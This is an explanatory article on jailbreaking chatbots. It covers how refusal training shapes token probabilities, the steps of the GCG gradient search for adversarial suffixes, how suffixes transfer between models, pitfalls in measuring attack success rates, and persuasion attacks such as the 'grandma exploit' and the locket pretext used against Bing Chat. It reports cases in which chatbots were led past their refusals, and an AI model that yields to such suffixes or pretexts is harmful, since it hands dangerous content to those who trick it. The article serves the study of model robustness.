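# Persuasion jailbreaks and gradient-found adversarial suffixes

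## Refusal training, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chatbot to do something it was trained to refuse. Two of the many kinds look unrelated but can produce the same forbidden answer. A persuasion jailbreak uses ordinary language to persuade or deceive the chatbot as one would a person. In one example, reported in Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI*, a user asks the chatbot to play a late grandmother who knew how to make something forbidden, and the chatbot explains how in character. An adversarial suffix is a string of near-gibberish added to the end of a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that leaves the harmful request undisguised and appends twenty tokens (short fragments of text) chosen by a search algorithm.

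It is easy to see why the grandmother pretext might work, since false pretexts also work on people. The adversarial suffix is stranger, because a person wouldn't hand over a confidential file just because the request ended in stray brackets and half-words. Which of these attacks had earlier research led people to expect, and what does it show about chatbots that both work? The answers depend on what a refusal is and how researchers count a successful attack.

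### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures unlikely tokens are drawn more often.

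The model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. The opening words therefore strongly affect the rest of the answer. An answer that begins "I cannot" will very probably continue as a refusal.

The first and longest stage of training only teaches a model to continue text. The resulting model, called a base model, will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two small base models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Google's Gemma to 85.4%. For the chat versions of the same models, which had gone through refusal training, the rates were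 0% and 2.1%.

Refusal training is a further round of training, or fine-tuning, that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically show the model examples of such requests paired with good refusals, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make those refusals more probable. They also let the model write its own answers, score them according to human preferences, and adjust the weights to favour high-scoring answers. The finished weights make "I cannot" a likely way to begin a reply to a harmful request, but no line of code in the model forbids a subject. Companies may also run filters around the model, but these are separate programs and not part of what the model has learned.

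Refusal training can change a model's probabilities mainly in the first few tokens of its answer. Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues then took the base model, which had no refusal training, and started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Training could therefore get most of the way to a safe-looking model just by making a few opening words likely, and the evidence suggests that this is roughly what happened. Over the course of a harmful answer, the trained model's probabilities differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens and much less after them. When the researchers gave refusal-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the models went from almost never producing harmful content to producing it more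 than half the time.

Those were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the shallowness is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that lowers the probability of unsafe tokens much further into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 9.0 on a log scale, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. The resulting models were also less likely to produce unsafe answers when the start of the answer was written for them.

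A model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on another without any jailbreak, as we would expect if refusal is a matter of probabilities. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 plainly worded harmful requests, twenty times each, varying only the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a different result (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) at least once. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, the share that changed from seed to seed was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. Some of this variation is grading noise. Results also varied more where the harm is debatable. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The models refused most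 requests every time, so the tendency to refuse is often very strong.

Wording, as well as chance, can affect whether a model refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, two versions of a technical question. Both asked for exactly the same information, but one sounded slightly more like it came from someone planning harm. The model refused that version and fully answered the other. The researchers argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the intent behind a request, which people can hide.

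OpenAI changed the training objective for GPT-5. A grader gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made models safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe as before on openly malicious ones. It should help especially against pretexts, because the safety score depends on what the answer reveals and not only on who seems to be asking. But training still only changes the probabilities of different answers, so it doesn't rule out unsafe ones.

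### Adversarial examples, access and transfer

Long before chatbots, researchers knew that a small, deliberate change to an input could cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees a panda, but the image classifier took it for a gibbon "with high confidence", according to OpenAI's account.

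The attackers had to know which way to push each pixel, and for that they used a gradient. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable quantity, that tells how fast some result would rise if that quantity rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights so that its error goes down. Goodfellow and colleagues kept the weights fixed and computed the gradient with respect to the image, then moved every pixel value a tiny step in whichever direction made the error go *up*:

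change = ε × sign(gradient of the error)

where ε is the size of the step. They explain the effect with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* inputs and the weights have average size *m*, then *n* well-chosen steps of size ε shift the total by ε × *m* × *n*. Nobody can see a single step, but an image has a great many pixels, and all the steps push the same way.

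Text does not allow such tiny steps, because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker has to swap whole tokens and can use the gradient only as a hint about which swaps to try. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the program of Zou and colleagues, works this way. Its suffixes resemble the altered panda in that a human reader sees the same harmful request as before, followed by gibberish. A pretext, by contrast, changes what the request appears to be, for a human reader as much as for the model.

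An attacker needs access to a model's weights to compute gradients, but can attempt a persuasion jailbreak through an ordinary chat window. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can usually only send inputs and see the outputs. For language models, the practical distinction is whether the attacker has access to the weights and gradients. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama, but companies keep the weights of most leading commercial chatbots private.

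Gradient search can threaten commercial models as well as open ones because of transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also succeeds against another. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried to explain why the same altered image often fools classifiers with different designs and training data. Zou and colleagues found something similar for text. They built suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, and the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen.

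Adversarial suffixes have an obvious weakness in that they look odd, and perplexity measures how odd. It is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary prose. Because the score depends on which language model is used, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the model with counts of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. A persuasion jailbreak written as a story about a grandmother would look like normal text on either measure.

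### What an attack success rate measures

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of tries, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model. Two such rates are comparable only if the number of tries, the requests, the target model and the judge all match, and in the published literature they often don't.

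The number of tries does the most damage. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that one try fails is 0.95, and the chance that forty in a row fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself forty times, or about 0.13. So the attack succeeds at least once in forty tries about 87% of the time. The general formula is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

for *K* tries with a chance of *p* each. The attack has not improved in any way between the 5% and the 87%. The attacker has only tried more often.

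Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mismatch in a published comparison. Its researchers had reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG on a Llama 2 model. But their method drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. A 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a different Llama 2 model each of 160 requests fifty times, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

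The formula has two conditions. First, the tries must vary. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if neither the prompt nor the model's output changes, forty tries achieve no more than one. Second, *p* must be the chance of success for each single request, because the same average over many requests can lead to very different results. Suppose the average is 5%. If every request has a 5% chance, forty tries get 87% of them through. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half none, forty tries get about 49% through. If one request in twenty always gets through and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however many tries are made. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect in their Llama 2 models. The single-try rate stayed near 20% across most temperature settings, but the rate over 49 tries rose at higher temperatures because more requests had a small chance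 of success instead of practically none.

A high success rate may also reflect the choice of requests more than the strength of the attack. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests behind the 83% figure were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests on political activity. So although the 83% figure is good evidence that retrying matters, it doesn't do much to show that the model is dangerous.

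GCG's success rate varies so much between target models that the figure is meaningless without the model's name. Zou and colleagues tried one collection of suffixes on the same 388 requests against several commercial chatbots, and counted a success if any suffix worked. The rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Google's PaLM 2, at 66%, is not directly comparable, because the attack had eight tries per prompt on that model and only one on the GPT and Claude models.

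The measured success rate of a jailbreak can double depending on how the answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model read the answers. An informal reading by hand suggested 42%. Checking only for refusal phrases can overstate success because an answer may contain none of them and still be useless to somebody who wants to do harm.

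Using the same judge throughout does not entirely solve the problem, because a judge can make different mistakes on different material. If α is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. They suspect that similar judging errors particularly affect results for adversarial suffixes. A gibberish suffix may cause the target model to produce a rambling answer that the judge misclassifies as harmful, which would overstate how effective suffixes are compared with plain-English attacks.

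## How gradient search finds an adversarial suffix

GCG finds a suffix by trial and error. It starts with filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time, looking for replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". After a few hundred replacements, the suffix is usually still gibberish, but the model often answers a request it would otherwise have refused. Zou and colleagues published the method in July 2023, and it is still the standard way to build such suffixes.

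### What the search aims for

An automatic search needs a number that shows whether a change to the suffix helped. The attacker wants a harmful answer, but most requests have many, and no simple formula covers them all. Zou and colleagues decided against writing out one harmful answer in full and searching for a suffix that made it likely, because the model might strongly favour another answer that was just as harmful, and the suffix would suit only one request.

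They aimed at the opening words instead. The target is a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. If the request were for a fake restaurant review, the target would be "Sure, here is a fake restaurant review". GCG then looks for the suffix that makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log *p*(target | prompt)

The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, including the request and the suffix. *p* is the probability that the answer begins with exactly the target. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so each target token adds a term to the loss. If the model is certain to begin with the target, the loss is zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8.

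Aiming at the opening works because refusal training is shallow, as Qi and colleagues described. Once the first few tokens agree to help, a refusal is unlikely to follow. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment without a suffix, in which the researchers wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a GCG target directly into the answers of five refusal-trained models and let the models continue. On average, the models produced harmful answers 49.6% of the time, so a suffix that only forced the opening would work about half the time on those models.

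The loss is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the attacker wants, and a search can lower it without producing anything harmful. Zou and colleagues saw this risk when they chose the target. If the target were only the word "Sure", the search might find a suffix instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In an experiment from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GCG suffixes made two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters (weights), respond with cheerful agreement and then write about Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their average harmfulness scores were 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.286 for Llama 3.1 8B.

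### Why text is hard to search

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible suffixes. The search is difficult because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but swapping a whole token is a large change, so the real effect may be nothing like the prediction. The number of suffixes alone isn't the problem, since the number of possible images is also astronomical.

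One way around this is to search over embeddings instead of tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with access to the model can adjust these numbers continuously, like the pixels of an image. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to build attacks this way. But the adjusted numbers usually don't correspond to any real token, and public chatbots generally accept only text.

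A month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, trying to make models produce specific toxic phrases. Altered images succeeded every time against each of the four image-reading models they tested. The better of two existing text attacks, using up to 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna.

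The text attacks' failure against Vicuna could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were bad at searching. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles they knew had solutions, because they had already found one for each by brute force on GPT-2, a small older model. The better attack solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens. The attacks were missing solutions that existed, so their failure against Vicuna was weak evidence that it was safe.

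### One step of the search

A 20-token suffix has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in a single token (20 positions times 32,000 tokens). Testing all of them would reveal the best next swap, but every test means running the model, and the search needs hundreds of swaps. GCG uses the gradient to decide which neighbours are worth testing. Each step has four parts:

1. GCG computes a gradient at each token position. To do this, it treats the choice of token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for the token in use and zeros for all the others. The gradient gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token took over the position. One backward pass through the model (the same calculation that training uses) yields all 640,000 estimates.
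2. At each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random, makes each one separately, and runs the model to find the true loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest true loss and starts again from there.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the target is the four tokens "Sure", ",", "here" and "is". At first the model gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.0001, because it is about to refuse. Once "Sure" is in place, the other three tokens are quite likely, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole target is 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.000036, which gives an initial loss of 10.2.

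In the first step, the swap with the best estimate turns out to be a dud, and the true loss rises to 10.9. Another swap, far down the shortlist, makes "Sure" twenty times more likely and brings the loss down to 7.2. GCG keeps that one. Two more steps might go as follows, if we assume for simplicity that only the probability of "Sure" changes:

| | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of the target | Loss |
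|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0001 | 0.000036 | 10.2 |
| After swap 1 | 0.002 | 0.00072 | 7.2 |
| After swap 2 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 4.0 |
| After swap 3 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 1.5 |

The model now begins with "Sure" more than half the time. None of the three swaps had to make sense to a human reader. Real searches usually make slower progress. The loss can also go up, because GCG keeps the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current suffix.

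A full run of 500 steps tests 256,000 suffixes. That is fewer than the number of suffixes that differ from the starting one by a single token, and a tiny fraction of the 10^90 possible suffixes. The search can succeed because each step builds on the last, and presumably because many different suffixes work, so it only has to find one. *HarmBench* (2024), a large comparison of jailbreak methods, reports that a run takes about 20 minutes per request on one A100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

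It isn't clear how much the gradient contributes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced GCG's shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. They made this comparison on a single small model, Qwen3-4B, and were studying prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something like an email so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. The result may not carry over to jailbreaks, but it suggests that the exact testing in part 3 may account for much of GCG's success. An attacker using random swaps wouldn't need gradients, but would still need to see the probabilities that the model assigns to the target.

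### The results of 2023

GCG is a small modification of an older method called AutoPrompt, which also uses gradients to shortlist tokens. At each step AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its tests over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and compared them on Vicuna 7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B:

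| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model output one exact harmful string | Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| | Llama 2 | 3% | 57% |
| Get an answer to one request, with a suffix made for it | Vicuna | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama 2 | 45% | 56% |
| Get answers to 25 requests with one shared suffix | Vicuna | 96% | 100% |
| | Llama 2 | 36% | 88% |
| Use the shared suffix on 100 new requests | Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
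| | Llama 2 | 35% | 84% |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that the older method did almost as well as the newer one, except at getting the model to output exact strings. The newer method's improvement shows up mainly on Llama 2, which had stronger refusal training.

A universal suffix is a single suffix that works on many requests. To build one, GCG adds up the losses for several requests and looks for swaps that reduce the total. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. On Llama 2, the universal suffix worked on 88% of the 25 requests it was built for, while suffixes built for one request each worked 56% of the time. This is surprising, because it should be harder to find one suffix that works on many requests. Perhaps using several requests at once keeps the search away from suffixes that depend on the wording of just one. The difference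 may also be luck, since the 88% comes from a single suffix.

Zou and colleagues then added up losses over several models as well as several requests, and tried the resulting suffixes on commercial chatbots. These are the success rates on 388 requests:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
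| Suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of the suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The Claude 1 column is for a version called Claude Instant. The second row tests the obvious alternative to a search, which is to ask for the target opening in plain English. That helped a little with the GPT models and not at all with the others. The gibberish suffixes did much better on every model except Claude 2. But joining three suffixes together lowered the success rate on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

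GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly an imitation of GPT-3.5. Research on images had already found that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitations. Zou and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the high rate on GPT-3.5 and add that the low rate on Claude 2 may be misleading for the same reason. Suffixes found using an imitation of Claude might have worked better on Claude.

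One of the researchers spent no more than 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. An attacker can therefore combine rewording with a suffix, and a failed suffix doesn't necessarily mean that the request can't succeed.

### Over-long searches and readable fragments

A longer search can produce a suffix that transfers less well to other models. Zou and colleagues ran one 500-step search on four Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested the suffix on other models along the way. The success rate on those other models rose in the first half of the search, while the loss dropped steeply, but began to fall in the second half as the loss levelled off.

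They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which a system fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A likely explanation is that the early swaps exploit weaknesses that many models share. Once the search has used those up, it can reduce the loss further only by exploiting quirks of the four models it is using, and some of these later swaps may damage whatever worked on other models. The loss measures only the models in the search, so it does not discourage such swaps. When the attacker's real target is a commercial chatbot, the loss uses the opening words as a proxy for a harmful answer and the open models as a proxy for the commercial one.

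Some suffixes contain readable fragments. Zou and colleagues show part of one that reads, in slightly broken English, as a request to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" next to it. This roughly matches the search's objective, even though the search began from an arbitrary starting point and had no rule favouring real words. Hofer and colleagues saw something similar in a string that got an agent to send an email, where one fragment among the junk resembled a promise to send one.

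These fragments make sense because the model also responds to ordinary instructions. An instruction to start with "Sure" makes that opening more likely, so a search that keeps whatever reduces the loss will sometimes keep pieces of one. The pixel changes in the altered panda, by contrast, don't mean anything. But these instructions probably aren't the main reason that suffixes work. Other successful suffixes don't contain them, and a plain-English request for the same opening worked 13.1% of the time on GPT-4 and never on PaLM 2, well below the rates for suffixes. Zou and colleagues thought readable fragments were more common when the search covered several requests and models, but they didn't measure this.

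### How well suffixes transfer

Transfer looks much less dependable after later experiments than it did in 2023. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, rebuilt suffixes from the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried them on a range of open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the bare request. The average rise was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. The suffixes did transfer to GPT-3.5, as Zou and colleagues had reported, but hardly at all to GPT-4.

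The title refers to universality across models. The suffixes generalized better across requests, at least on weakly trained models, where most also worked on new kinds of harmful request. How easily a model broke depended on its type of refusal training. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers refused plain requests well enough, but suffixes broke them easily. Models trained on preferences between answers, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, were far harder to break, even when the search ran directly on them.

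The results also depend heavily on luck. When Meade and colleagues ran three searches on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 together, two of the three resulting suffixes got no harmful answers from either model. A paper that reports the best suffix from a few runs can make the attack look much more effective than one that reports the average.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) dealt with luck by running GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests for each of four small open models. They then tried the resulting 10,000 suffixes per model on the other requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for and worked on others. Similarity between two requests accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over. On three of the four models, the best predictor was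 how far the suffix pushed the model's internal activity away from its refusal direction, a pattern that is strong when the model refuses. This helps explain universal suffixes, because the topic of the request shouldn't matter much if a suffix weakens refusal in general.

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is relatively hard to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen2.5 did to Llama 3.2.

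A transfer test that Hofer and colleagues published in June 2026 includes much stronger models. They took GCG strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them elsewhere without further searching. Some of the strings had been through a search on a single task, and others, the universal ones, through a search on many tasks:

| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
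| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings transferred fairly well to much larger models from the same family but almost completely failed outside it. The universal strings were weaker on the source model but stronger on other models in the family, which fits the idea that a narrow search picks up quirks that don't carry over. An automated attack that wrote its injections in plain language, often as fake orders from an authority, did about twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B.

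These were prompt injections, so the percentages don't measure jailbreak rates. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, also lists poor transfer to strongly trained or closed models as a limitation of several newer gradient attacks. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all date from 2025, and there seems to be no published test of GCG suffixes on a leading model released in 2026.

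### Larger models and reasoning models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models and found that it worked less well on the larger ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), 39.9% on Llama 3.2 (1 billion), and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). They suggest that a larger model's loss varies in a more complicated way, so the search gets stuck more easily.

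The experiment can't show that size was responsible. The three models come from three companies with different refusal training, and only GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers. The search was also small, testing 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in total instead of the original 256,000. A bigger search might have done better on the biggest model.

Comparisons within a single family of models are more informative, but their results conflict. *HarmBench* covers six families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and reports no link between size and robustness. GCG succeeded 31.8% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that the chat versions of Qwen2.5 became steadily harder to attack as their size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

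The disagreement may come from the sizes of the models tested. Howe and colleagues included models so small that they were poor at refusing. Without any attack, the smallest handled only about 56% of the harmful requests correctly, compared with 98% for the largest. The researchers counted only requests that a model had refused beforehand, but a model that barely manages to refuse is probably easier to jailbreak. *HarmBench* starts at 7 billion parameters, where this problem has mostly disappeared.

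Howe and colleagues also attacked models without refusal training that only sorted texts into categories, such as spam and not spam. Larger models were not always harder to fool, and one spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than another with 124 million. Howe and colleagues think size helps mainly because larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. That would fit the large differences between model families. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG with the original settings succeeded on 77% of requests to Mistral but only 5% of requests to Llama 3 8B. The paper attributes the difference to Meta's refusal training.

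There is little evidence so far that reasoning protects models against GCG. It might help against GCG in particular because the first words a reasoning model writes are part of its reasoning, not its answer, and it has hundreds of tokens in which to recognise that the request is harmful. In the experiment by Hofer and colleagues, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary version. Tan and colleagues got a higher success rate on GPT-OSS with requests for harmful computer code (12.3%) than with a standard set of harmful requests (4.0%). They suggest that the model's reasoning depends on recognising harm, which is harder with code.

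Almost all the published evidence on the leading commercial models is about transfer. Companies can block known suffixes without telling anyone, so a low success rate may partly reflect a patch. More importantly, if a suffix from Qwen3-4B fails on GPT-5, that shows the two models have different weaknesses, but not how GPT-5 would fare against a search on its own weights. In tests by Meade and colleagues, suffixes built on other models did nothing to Llama 2 7B, while the suffix that Zou and colleagues built on Llama 2 itself worked on 84% of new requests. Only the companies, or people they give access to, can run such a search on a closed model.

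## How persuasion and false pretexts obtain compliance

In the best-known persuasion jailbreak, the user asks a chatbot to play a dead grandmother. This "grandma exploit" spread in April 2023 among users of Clyde, a chatbot that the messaging service Discord had built on OpenAI's technology. In the exchange Kotaku printed, the user said the grandmother had worked in a weapons factory and used to describe the production steps at bedtime. The user also said that she had been very sweet and that they missed her. Clyde listed specific ingredients, warned that the product was dangerous and told the user to get some rest.

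A variation that worked on ChatGPT was a request for a film script in which a grandmother gets her grandson to sleep by reciting the source code of malicious software. The user who posted it wrote, in a message reproduced by Gizmodo Australia, that it had failed at first and needed more "abstraction". Other users left out the grandmother and asked Clyde for an episode of a television cartoon in which the heroes make the same weapon. Clyde refused, then complied when a user specified that the heroes would discourage others from doing it.

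*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) classes the grandma exploit as an emotional appeal, which describes part of it. The user's grief is a reason to be kind, but it doesn't affect whether the instructions are safe to give out. The user also asked Clyde to play a part, and the cartoon version worked without any grief. Nobody seems to have tested the story with and without the emotion, so the role-play may be the main reason the exploit worked.

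### Deception, pressure, gradual commitment and role-play

Security specialists call this sort of trick social engineering, meaning an attack that manipulates people instead of breaking into machines. The term covers methods that work in different ways. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of attacks on people, lists five principles of persuasion, one of which combines liking, similarity and deception. This grouping suits con artists, who usually have to be likeable and lie at the same time. In a model, however, complying because of a lie is a different fault from complying because of flattery, and fixing one may not help with the other.

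A pretext is a lie about the facts. In October 2023 a user named Shiryaev showed Microsoft's Bing Chat a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs, and asked it to read the text. Bing Chat recognised the CAPTCHA and refused. Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* describes how Shiryaev then pasted the same image onto a picture of a locket and asked for help reading the only memento of a dead grandmother, and Bing Chat read out the text.

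If Shiryaev's story had been true, reading the locket would have been harmless, and a person who believed him would have been right to help. A chatbot more inclined to refuse would have stopped him, but it would also have turned away people with real lockets. A chatbot can rarely check what users tell it, so it should consider how much harm its answer would do if the story were false. Reading an inscription would do very little harm, but weapon instructions would do so much that no unverified story should be enough to obtain them.

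Pressure and flattery are different because they give the model no reason to think that the request is acceptable. Praising a chatbot's explanations doesn't make a dangerous explanation safer. If the praise changes the outcome, that is a failure of resolve, and developers could train it away with little harm to honest users by teaching the model to treat a request the same with and without the praise. Urgency is a harder case because a claim that somebody has swallowed poison and needs help within minutes is both pressure and a reason to answer. If the claim is false, it is also a pretext.

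With gradual commitment, the attacker begins with a harmless request and works up to the forbidden one. Every message may be polite and truthful. If the model would refuse the last request on its own, judging that request separately is enough to stop the attack. But if the attacker splits a dangerous answer into harmless-looking pieces and never asks for the whole, the model, or a filter around it, has to consider the pieces together.

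Role-play needn't deceive anybody. The user and the chatbot may both treat the grandmother as fictional, and novelists have good reasons to ask for villains. But instructions in a story work just as well as instructions in a manual. A model can write the villain and leave out the working details if it judges its answer by the content and ignores the fictional setting. Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots* describes a study in which researchers got several kinds of criminal advice from chatbots by having them take on personas.

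Real jailbreaks mix these methods. The grandma exploit combined role-play with an appeal to sympathy, and the locket story combined a pretext with the same appeal. When such a jailbreak succeeds, it is hard to tell which part of the message was responsible.

### Forty persuasion techniques

To find out which kinds of persuasion work on a chatbot, and how often, Zeng and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 40 techniques from research in psychology, sociology, marketing and other fields. They say these fall into 13 broad strategies, although their table lists 15. Some techniques appeal to evidence, logic or experts. Others use compliments, favours, shared values, storytelling or time pressure. Two depend on the order of requests. "Foot-in-the-door" starts with a small request, and "door-in-the-face" starts with an excessive one so that the next looks modest. The researchers label 31 techniques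 ethical and nine unethical, including threats, rumours and misrepresentation.

The taxonomy leaves out role-play, which Zeng and colleagues regard as a way of giving a model unusual instructions, whereas persuasion treats the model as something that communicates like a person. The taxonomy lists deception as a single strategy with three techniques, but deception must be much more common in practice, because a program told to use "expert endorsement" for a request that no expert has endorsed has to invent the endorsement.

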